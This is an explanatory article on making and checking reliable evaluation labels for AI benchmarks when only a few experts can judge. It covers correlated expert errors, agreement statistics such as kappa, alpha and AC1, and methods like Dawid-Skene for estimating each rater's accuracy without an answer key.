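# Reliable evaluation labels when very few experts can judge the answers

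## What an evaluation label is and why few experts make it hard to trust

Researchers measure what an AI system can do by giving it questions and comparing its answers with recorded ones. Each question, or each output to be graded, is an *item*. An item's *label* is the recorded verdict, which can be a correct answer, a grade, or a note of which of two outputs is better. The labels together make up the *answer key*. A score depends on the key as well as on the system, because a right answer to an item with a wrong label counts as a mistake. Evaluators usually guard against wrong labels by asking more people. In some fields, only a handful of people can tell a right answer from a wrong one, so evaluators need other ways to make and check labels.

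Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions for AI systems, has an item of this kind. It gives a line of Palmyrene, the Aramaic dialect of central Syria, from a Roman tombstone and asks for a translation. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) print the question without its answer in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The stone comes from South Shields in northern England, and Mullen (2022) translates the line as "Regina, the freedwoman of Barates, alas". No other inscription from Roman Britain has a line of Palmyrene. If the answer key gives the same translation, how does anyone know it is right?

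Someone who reads Latin can work out part of the Palmyrene text, because the stone also carries a Latin epitaph. In the translation at Sitelines' *South Shields vicus, Roman tombstone of Regina*, Barates of Palmyra sets up the stone for Regina, "his freedwoman and wife", aged 30. The Latin supports the two names and "freedwoman" but not "alas", and it would tempt a guesser to add "wife", which is not in Mullen's translation of the Palmyrene. To get "alas", one needs someone who reads Palmyrene, or a published reading by someone who did. People who look it up will tend to consult the same few books, and those who use the same edition don't count as independent sources. The Sitelines entry and Epigraphic Database Heidelberg's *Epitaph from Arbeia*, for example, both refer to the 1965 corpus of Roman inscriptions from Britain and to a 1977 catalogue of sculpture.

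As a precaution, the exam's organisers required every contributor to supply a written rationale with the answer. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields also read each question in the first round, but a reviewer with a graduate degree in classics may not know any Palmyrene.

### Agreement and correctness

A *rater* is anyone or anything that assigns labels, such as a professor, a paid layperson or an AI model. An *expert* is a person who can judge an item correctly, on its merits, clearly more often than an educated outsider can. *Reliability* is how far repeated labelling, by the same or different raters, gives the same result. It is easily confused with *validity*, which is how far the labels capture what the evaluation is meant to measure.

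Labels can be consistent without being correct. If three cell biologists in 1950 had set the label for an exam question about the number of chromosomes in a human body cell, all three would have written 48, and they would have written it again a year later. The correct number is 46. Ferguson-Smith (2015), in *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, counts at least 40 studies over 33 years that confirmed the wrong figure.

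Tjio and Levan (1956) corrected the number in *The Chromosome Number of Man*. Using cultured cells and a better way of spreading the chromosomes apart, they found 46 in 261 of 265 cells. It matters more for labels that earlier researchers had seen the right number and taken it for a fault in their material. Theophilus Painter, who settled on 48 in the early 1920s, noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. Tjio and Levan also mention a team that abandoned a study of human liver cells because it repeatedly counted 46 chromosomes and could not find all 48. These researchers agreed with the textbook partly because they expected its number to be right, so each new confirmation of 48 added much less evidence than it seemed to.

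### Three kinds of scarcity

Experts can be scarce because few qualified people exist. Offering more money will not produce another reader of Palmyrene, for example, before the evaluation is due, so the evaluator can only get more out of the few judgements available.

In other fields, many people are qualified but few will take the job. They may have better-paid work, an employer who forbids it, or no use for the credit. Money and recognition help here. Humanity's Last Exam offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. It also offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

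In other cases, experts exist and are willing but can't spare the hours. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology*, recruited 41 pathologists and pathology residents to mark dividing cells in images of brain tumours. They limited each person to 48 images, which took about half an hour, because they feared that a longer session would tire people. At that pace, one pass through 5,000 images would take a pathologist about 52 hours. Recruiting more experts helps with this kind of shortage, and so does sending them only the items that need them.

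The shortage of qualified experts has grown because AI systems now give answers that most specialists cannot check. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, argue that people can no longer reliably both write questions that challenge the best systems and supply verified answers to those questions.

### Three kinds of label

What makes a label wrong depends on what the label is about. Some labels record a fact that someone could settle, at least in principle, such as a chromosome count or the meaning of a Palmyrene word. Settling the word's meaning might take a new inscription or a better dictionary. Experts can all be wrong about these labels, and later evidence can show that they were.

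Other labels are forecasts, such as whether a tumour will return within five years or whether a bank will fail. Nobody can know the answer on the day of labelling, but the outcome will eventually settle it, regardless of expert opinion. The evaluator can either wait for the outcome or use the experts' guesses in the meantime.

Other labels are judgements of quality, such as which of two essays is better written. One can check whether a rater applied a stated standard consistently, or whether the label matches what most qualified readers think, but there is no fact independent of opinion that all those readers could have missed. Humanity's Last Exam avoids this problem by excluding open-ended questions and subjective interpretations.

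Labels often mix fact and opinion. A grade for a medical answer may combine a fact about a drug dose with a view about tone, and an evaluator who records the two separately will at least know which part somebody could check. The distinction also limits where the arithmetic of voting applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states that all such results require a decision that can be correct or incorrect by an external standard. "Right 80% of the time" therefore has a plain meaning for a translation or a forecast, but not for a judgement of quality until somebody defines what counts as right.

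### Why a majority vote helps

Take three experts who each judge a yes-or-no item correctly 80% of the time, and whose mistakes have nothing to do with one another. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

- all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512
- exactly two right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384

The sum is 0.896, so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such experts, it is right 94.2% of the time. Three experts are all wrong on only 0.8% of items (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), so when all three agree, they are right about 98.5% of the time.

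The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are right or wrong independently, each with the same chance above one half of being right, then the chance of a correct majority rises as the group grows through odd sizes, and it approaches certainty. If each voter's chance is below one half, the majority's chance falls instead. For example, three experts who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35.2% of the time.

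Voting does work in practice. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms. A majority rule caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

### When experts share their mistakes

Evaluators often keep raters apart to make their judgments independent. This stops raters from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistakes because of what they had in common beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared working conditions among the causes that make isolated people err together. Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who had the same theoretical assumptions and had seen the same apparently safe bank balance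 sheets.

In a small field these common causes are hard to avoid. If only five people in the world can judge an item, some of them probably taught the others, and all of them have read the same few books. Their mistakes are then *correlated errors*, meaning that if one expert makes a mistake, another is more likely to make the same one.

Suppose the three experts from before all rely on one handbook for half of the items, and the handbook is right 80% of the time. On those items, they are either all right or all wrong. They judge the other half independently, as before. Each expert is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right on 84.8% of items, which halves the gain from voting. All three are wrong on 10.4% of items, thirteen times as many as before, and a unanimous verdict is right about 86% of the time, down from 98.5%.

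Adding experts would not fix this. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) model a panel whose members all judge the same body of evidence, as they think many expert panels do. As the panel grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. When the evidence is misleading, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding members makes the panel more likely to be wrong.

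Experts' judgments can be correlated even when the experts weigh the evidence differently. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modeled the correlation between two judges using five factors, including the weights each judge gives to the available cues. They found that correlation among the cues was central. If the signs that experts look for tend to appear together, experts who trust different signs will still reach the same verdict.

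Gu and colleagues' study of tumour images shows which errors a majority vote removes. To provide a reference, a neuropathologist identified the dividing cells with the help of a special stain that the 41 participants did not see. The researchers then formed random groups of participants and kept the cells that more than half of a group had marked.

| Raters voting | Share of marked cells that were truly dividing | Share of dividing cells found |
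|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 69.9% |
| 37 | 96.6% | 72.4% |

Majority voting removed nearly all the false alarms, because different people raised different ones, but most of the misses remained. If 37 raters each found two-thirds of the cells independently, their majority would find about 98% of them. The actual majority found 72.4%, because most participants overlooked the same cells.

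### The effective number of independent raters

A formula from survey statistics puts a figure on the loss. Let *n* raters have errors of equal variance *s*², and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two of them: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together. The average of their errors has variance

(*s*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The average of *m* fully independent raters would have variance *s*² / *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent raters:

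*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Five experts with *r* = 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent experts. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so with *r* = 0.5 no number of experts counts as more than 2.

| Raters | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
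| no limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such ceilings for sources of estimates in general and called them "remarkably low".

The best measurements of *r* come from AI models acting as raters, because researchers can run many of them on items with known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation of their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent raters. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, against about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Kohli estimates that ten ordinary human annotators count as four to six on the same material. That implies an *r* of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, but these annotators were reading everyday sentences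 and have far less training in common than the specialists in a small field.

The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel adds, but it doesn't indicate how often the panel is right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of AI models on 400 pairs of answers. Three leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.56 and an effective number of only 1.4, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Five weaker models had an effective number of 2.8, but their majority was right 70.5% of the time. A few very good raters with shared blind spots can therefore be right more often than a more varied group of weaker ones.

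It is hard to estimate *r* for human experts because one has to know when each expert was wrong. That takes items with trusted answers, and a field with five experts has few of those. Agreement statistics cannot replace trusted answers, because experts who share a mistake produce the same figures as experts who agree because they are right. An evaluator can still apply the formula to a plausible range of *r*, such as 0.2 to 0.5. Five experts count as about 2.8 independent experts when *r* is 0.2 and about 1.7 when it is 0.5.

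## Measuring agreement among two to five experts

An evaluator who has a few experts and no trusted answers can still measure how often the experts give the same label. Low agreement is a useful warning, since if two people give different answers to a factual question, at least one of them is wrong. High agreement is harder to interpret, because even people who label at random will agree on many items.

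### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two experts each judge whether 100 answers from an AI system are correct:

| | Expert B: yes | Expert B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A: yes | 45 | 5 |
| Expert A: no | 5 | 45 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which the labels match, here 90%. Some of those matches could occur by chance, because each expert says yes half of the time and two people who chose labels by tossing coins would match on about 50% of the items.

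*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement beyond that level:

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the observed agreement, and *e* is the *chance agreement*, the agreement expected if each expert kept the same overall frequency of each label but ignored the items. It equals the product of the two experts' frequencies for each label, added up across labels. In this case that is 0.5 × 0.5 for yes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for no, or 0.5. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

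Cohen's kappa takes exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels, but every item must have the same number of labels (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*).

### Missing ratings and numerical scores

Busy experts rarely label every item. *Krippendorff's alpha* copes with the gaps, and it works with any number of raters:

alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same item. *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. For categories, two labels disagree by 0 if they match and by 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, the evaluator can use the squared difference, so scores of 2 and 5 disagree nine times as much as scores of 2 and 3. For the table above, alpha is 0.80, the same as kappa.

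*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) needed both features because its annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and not every annotator rated every pair. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

For numerical scores there is also the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items:

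ICC = *V*(items) / (*V*(items) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error))

*V* stands for variance. The rater term covers experts who are stricter or more lenient across the board, and the error term covers everything else. If the variances are 6, 1 and 3, the ICC is 6/10, or 0.60. An evaluator who only wants to rank the items can drop the rater term, since uniform strictness doesn't change an expert's ranking. The ICC is then 6/9, or 0.67. Papers should report which version they used.

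| Measure | Number of raters | Labels | Copes with missing ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | two at a time | categories | no |
| Cohen's kappa | two | categories | no |
| Fleiss' kappa | three or more | categories | no |
| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | categories, ranks or numbers | yes |
| Intraclass correlation | two or more | numbers | yes |

### When one label dominates

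Now suppose the AI system is better and most of its answers are right. Both experts say yes to 90 of the 100 items, and they split on the other 10, five each way. Percent agreement is still 90%. But each expert now says yes 95% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05.

Kappa has fallen from 0.8 to just below zero, with the same number of disagreements as before. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, reports a nearly identical case. Its two raters each approved 95% of the question-and-answer pairs and agreed on 90.4% of them, but kappa was −0.011. If both raters use the same single label for every item, the formula divides zero by zero. That is probably why *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.00 for a feature on which its raters agreed about all 14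 models.

Kappa can fall even when the experts are as accurate as before, because it depends on the share of the AI's answers that are right. Suppose two experts each judge 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong answers correctly, and err independently. They agree on 90.5% of items whatever the mix, but their kappa is 0.81 if half of the answers are right and 0.25 if 98% are. Comparing kappas across two sets of items can therefore mislead even when the same people labelled both.

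Still, a kappa near zero points to a gap in the evidence. In the example with 90 joint yeses, the two experts said no to 10 items between them but never to the same one, so the labels don't show that either expert can recognise a wrong answer. If the evaluation is meant to catch wrong answers, 90% agreement is a poor guide to how well the experts will catch them.

### Gwet's AC1 and the objections to it

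The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which corrects for chance agreement differently from kappa. In AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he argues that kappa treats every rating as a potential guess, whereas experts recognise the textbook cases and guess only on the hard ones. He concludes that the correction should cover only the hard cases.

Nobody knows which ratings were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels split. For yes-or-no items, let *p* be the average share of yeses. The estimated share of guesses is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and close to 0 when nearly all the labels are the same. Two guesses match half of the time, so chance agreement is half the estimated share of guesses, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.95, the estimated share of guesses is 19% and chance agreement is 0.095. AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.095)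 / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89, compared with −0.05 for kappa.

In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) recommend AC1 for general use. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or communities. They agreed 84% of the time. Kappa was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −1 to 1, while AC1 was 0.88.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree*. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises, yet AC1 subtracts less for it. In their example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those frequencies. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. The example above has the same problem. Two people who said yes at random 95% of the time would typically agree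 on 90.5% of the items. Their AC1 would be 0.895, slightly higher than the experts' 0.890.

Whether Gwet's correction is reasonable depends on why one label dominates. It is reasonable if the experts recognise the common case when they see it, but if they choose the common label when unsure, that habit raises AC1. The labels alone can't show which is happening. In Zec and colleagues' data, evaluators also classified the design of each trial, with an AC1 of 0.78 and a kappa of 0.23. Zec and colleagues explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to tell the less common designs from the usual one, so AC1 was high even though, by that account, the evaluators could not do part of the task.

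AC1 measures something different from kappa and cannot fix it. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this debate. For two experts and a yes-or-no label, the evaluator can avoid choosing between them by publishing the four counts in the table. Readers can then compute whichever statistic they prefer and see how often the experts agreed on the rare label.

### How little a small sample shows

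Experts who are short of time may label only 20 items in common. Suppose they agree on 16, or 80%. A standard 95% interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

( *a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ),

where *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96.

| Items | Observed agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
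| 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

With 20 items, then, the data are consistent with experts who disagree on two items in five and with experts who disagree on one in twelve. If yes and no are equally common, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2*a* − 1, so the range for kappa is even wider, from about 0.17 to 0.84.

Scoring more items narrows the interval only for these two experts. The calculation treats them as fixed, so the interval does not describe agreement with a third. Even if three experts scored enough items for the evaluator to know exactly how strict each of them is on average, the evaluator would still know little about how much strictness varies among experts in general. If strictness follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for its true standard deviation runs from about half to more than six times the observed value with three experts, and from 0.6 to 2.9 times with five.

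Counting pairs of experts makes the evidence look larger than it is. Five experts form ten pairs, but each expert belongs to four of them, so one expert who judges differently from the rest can lower four of the ten agreement scores.

James distinguishes two kinds of intraclass correlation. One treats the raters as a sample from a larger population, and the other treats them as the only raters of interest. If the panel includes every living expert, the second kind fairly describes the field today. If the evaluator wants to claim that other qualified people would give similar labels, the panel is a very small sample.

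### When there is only one expert

With only one expert, the evaluator can't measure agreement between people but can still test the expert's self-consistency by repeating some earlier items in later batches, unmarked and after a long enough gap that the expert is unlikely to remember them. The share of repeats that get the same label is the expert's *test-retest* agreement.

When an expert changes the label of an item that has one right answer, at least one of the two labels is wrong. If 20% of the repeated items get a different label the second time, at least 10% of the labels across both rounds are wrong, so accuracy on the repeated items is at most 90%. An expert who never changes a label can still be wrong every time, as the cell biologists who counted 48 human chromosomes instead of 46 could have been.

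*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) had a person and the AI model GPT-4o label the topics of the same news articles twice. The person's alpha across the two rounds was about 0.80, and the model's was 0.93. The model's higher consistency doesn't show that its labels were more accurate, because a program that gave every article the same topic would also be perfectly consistent.

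Self-consistency can also vary widely between labels in the same task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), annotators marked errors in AI-written descriptions of 30 video clips twice. For the Italian descriptions, kappa between the two rounds was 0.66 for wording that sounded like English and 0.19 for a missing name. Only eight of the 24 error types in Italian, and two in German, were common enough to yield an estimate. Evaluators should therefore include items with rare labels among those they repeat, or they may be unable to estimate consistency for those labels.

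Showing an expert the same item twice can introduce bias. For example, an expert who remembers the item may copy the old label. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes a consistency test for experts who compare items in pairs. If an expert prefers essay A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits all three judgements. The evaluator can look for such inconsistencies without showing the same pair twice.

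Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) advise in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that one careful person may be enough where a label has an objective true value, such as whether an AI agent's tool call succeeded, but that subjective labels such as tone need several people. Relying on one person is sensible when anyone could check the answer. A translation from Palmyrene also has an objective answer, but if one careful reader gets it wrong, few other people could spot the mistake.

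### Five procurement experts

Even with several experts, it is worth collecting repeat labels from each expert. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, recommend measuring consistency within raters as well as between them, because the two measures together help to distinguish ambiguous items from subjective ones. If experts keep changing their own labels, the item or the instructions may be unclear. If each expert is consistent but they disagree with one another, they may hold settled views that conflict.

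Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) collected both figures in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*. Five people with procurement experience sorted sentences from commercial documents, most of them in French, by the kind of reason to buy each one gave. The four categories were performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety, and no persuasive value. The set held 389 different sentences plus 111 repeats. The researchers measured each expert's self-consistency on 62 repeated items.

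When the experts saw a sentence again, they gave it the same category 71% to 90% of the time, depending on the expert. Changes clustered on sentences that offered more than one kind of reason. Fleiss' kappa between experts was about 0.28.

Those figures are on different scales, since the first is raw agreement and kappa corrects for chance agreement. As a rough conversion, if the four categories were equally common, chance agreement would be 25%, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean that two experts agreed on 46% of sentences. If one category took 70% of the labels and the others 10% each, the same kappa would mean 65% agreement. Either way, the experts agreed with themselves more than with one another, although they had helped to write the category definitions, and more care from each expert would not have closed that gap.

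With 62 repeats, the figures for individual experts are also imprecise. The 95% interval is about 59% to 81% for the least consistent expert and about 80% to 95% for the most consistent, so the five can't be ranked with much confidence.

### The reliability of an average

Evaluators often score a system against the average of several experts' scores, which is more stable than one expert's. Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula for the gain in 1910. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores, such as the single-rater intraclass correlation, then the reliability of the average of *k* comparable raters is

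*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.5, three raters give 1.5 / 2, or 0.75, and five give 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

| Reliability of one rater | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The evaluator can also solve the formula for the number of raters needed to reach a target *R*, which is *k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*)). If *r* is 0.5, reaching an *R* of 0.8 takes four raters.

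*R* predicts how closely this panel's average would track the average of another panel of the same size and kind. It does not mean that the experts agree any better. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts in 28 languages that people labelled for emotion, likewise notes that more labels per item tend to make the pooled label more repeatable, while agreement between annotators does not depend on how many there are.

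The formula also counts errors that experts share as reliability. Suppose the variance in scores consists of 4 parts real differences in quality, 2 parts errors that all the experts share, and 4 parts errors specific to each expert. One expert's reliability is (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6, and the formula gives 0.88 for five. But averaging shrinks only the individual errors, from 4 to 0.8. Real differences in quality account for 4 / 6.8, or 59%, of the variance in the average, and adding more experts could not raise that share above 67%. The same limit keeps the effective number of independent raters low.

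### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often compare their agreement figures with a fixed scale. In the best-known one, published in 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch called a kappa of up to 0.20 slight agreement, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. The kappa range of 0.17 to 0.84 in the earlier 20-item example spans all five categories.

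Researchers also apply the scale to other statistics. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, uses it to describe an AC1 of 0.879 as "substantial to near-perfect" agreement. Vach and Gerke reject this use because AC1 is usually higher than kappa on the same labels, often by a lot.

The customary alpha threshold of 0.8 comes from Klaus Krippendorff's advice to researchers who classify texts. He told them to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds are rules of thumb for how much disagreement is acceptable in a study, and were not derived from the acceptable error rate for an answer key.

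How often two experts can disagree and still reach an alpha of 0.8 depends on how common each label is. With two equally common labels, they can disagree on 10% of items. If one label makes up 95% of the total, they can disagree on only about 2%.

Meeting the threshold also does not guarantee accuracy. If two equally good experts do better than chance, err independently and agree on 90% of yes-or-no items, each is right about 95% of the time. But if they learned the same mistaken rule, they can reach the same alpha while being wrong on most items.

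Requiring a minimum alpha can make a test worse. If the experts' agreement falls below the minimum, an evaluator can raise alpha by deleting the items they disagreed on. This removes some of the test's hardest questions without making the experts any more knowledgeable.

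## Estimating each expert's accuracy without an answer key

Agreement statistics describe a panel as a whole, but settling a disagreement requires knowing which expert is usually right. One shortcut is to treat the most senior expert's labels as correct and grade everyone else against them. Walter and Irwig point out that this biases estimates of the other raters' error rates. Suppose a senior expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no items, a junior colleague is right on 95%, and they err independently. They agree on 86% of items, so the junior colleague, though more accurate, appears to be right only 86% of the time.

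Several methods work without an answer key by estimating every expert's accuracy at once from the pattern of agreement among them. They all assume that people who know the answers tend to agree with one another, while people who guess agree with others only by chance.

### Why it takes three experts

The simplest case has yes-or-no items, experts who are as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and mistakes that are independent. If two experts have accuracies *p* and *q*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

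*a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

An expert's *competence* is 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for someone who answers by tossing a coin and 1 for someone who is always right.

Two experts who agree on 82% of items have competences that multiply to 0.64. Both could have a competence of 0.8, meaning each is right 90% of the time. Or one could be right every time and the other 82% of the time, and the labels would not show which expert was which. A third expert adds one unknown accuracy but two new agreement rates, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies.

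Suppose A and B agree on 82% of items, A and C on 74%, and B and C on 68%. Then:

- competence of A × competence of B = 0.64
- competence of A × competence of C = 0.48
- competence of B × competence of C = 0.36

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence, 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.853. A's competence is 0.924, so B's is 0.693 and C's is 0.520. The accuracies of A, B and C are about 96%, 85% and 76%.

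The same agreement rates fit three experts who are right 4%, 15% and 24% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume that the experts do better than chance.

These estimates can change the answer key. When A disagrees with both B and C, a majority vote goes against A, but A is right in 59% of these disputes if yes and no are equally common. This is because the odds that A is right on any one item are about 25 to 1, while the odds for B and C are 5.5 to 1 and 3.2 to 1, which multiply to only 17 to 1.

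Small samples make the estimates unreliable. If the three experts labelled 100 items in common, chance could easily change the number on which B and C agree by five. If B and C agreed on 73% of the items instead of 68%, the estimated accuracies would be 91%, 89% and 79%. If they agreed on 63%, A's estimated accuracy would be 104%, which is impossible.

### The Dawid-Skene method

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a more general method, developed for errors in patients' records. It works with any number of categories and gives each expert an *error matrix*, which holds the probability that the expert gives each label for each true answer.

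The matrix matters because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of errors an expert makes. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020) fitted the method to five dentists' readings of dental X-rays. They estimated that one dentist recognised 99% of healthy teeth but only 41% of decayed ones, while another recognised 69% of healthy teeth and 91% of decayed ones. A rating of "decayed" from the first dentist is therefore much stronger evidence of decay than the same rating from the second.

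The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each item, set the starting probability of each answer to the share of experts who chose it.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct. Average them over all items to estimate how common each answer is. Then fill in each expert's error matrix by counting how often the expert gave each label to items of each true category. An item that is 70% likely to be a yes counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no.
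3. Recalculate the probabilities for each item. The probability of an answer is proportional to how common that answer is, multiplied by the probability that each expert would give the label he or she gave if that answer were true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The agreement rates in the earlier example mean that, out of 100 items, all three experts agree on 62, C dissents alone on 20, B on 12 and A on 6. A simplified run starts from the majority's answers and estimates a single accuracy for each expert. A matches the majority on 94 items, B on 88 and C on 80. The next round lowers B to 86% and C to 77%, because a dissent by A now counts for more. Further rounds of this procedure, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", lead to the same 96%, 85% and 76% as the algebra.

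Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example of step 3 in which the method overrules a majority. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 the other 80%. Two annotators label an item category 1, but they also give that label to 40% and 30% of category 2 items, respectively. A third annotator, who is right at least 80% of the time in both categories, labels the item category 2.

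- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 1 therefore has a probability of 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, despite having two of the three votes. The probability is this low in large part because category 1 is rare. If both categories were equally common, it would be 34%.

With few experts and few items, the method has too many numbers to estimate from the data. In Dawid and Skene's data, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them rated every patient three times. The method has to estimate 63 free numbers, for the error matrices and category frequencies, from 315 ratings.

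When Pullin and colleagues analysed these data with the single best-fitting set of parameter values, every patient's most likely category had a probability of at least 98%. When they averaged over all plausible sets, five patients' categories were less certain, one with a probability of only 62%. Averaging is safer, but it needs a starting assumption. Their default is equivalent to eight imaginary ratings per category, 60% of them correct. The method placed only one of the 45 patients in the rarest category, so for an anaesthetist who rated each patient once, the estimated accuracy on that category depended more on the imaginary ratings than on real ones.

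### Two experts and two sets of items

An evaluator with only two experts can make up for the missing third by using two sets of items. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed this for medical tests. Two yes-or-no tests have four possible joint results, so each group of patients supplies three independent proportions, and two groups supply six. There are also six unknowns: a false-positive and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of sick people in each group. The equations have a solution if three conditions hold:

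- The tests err independently once the patient's true state is fixed.
- Each test has the same error rates in both groups.
- The groups differ in how common the disease is.

As before, there is also a mirror-image solution, which one rules out by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine. They used data from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium, and estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease. They estimated that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in an earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. That comparison doesn't cover false alarms. Hui and Walter say that independence is reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test,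 but two skin tests do not fit that description well.

To use this method for labels, an evaluator could have the same two experts grade answers from both a weak AI system and a strong one. The share of right answers would differ between the systems, as the method requires. But the experts' error rates would probably differ too, because a strong system's mistakes tend to be harder to spot, and that would make the estimates wrong. Randomly splitting one set of answers in half would keep the error rates equal, but the share of right answers would also be nearly equal, and the equations would have no usable solution.

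### Cultural consensus theory

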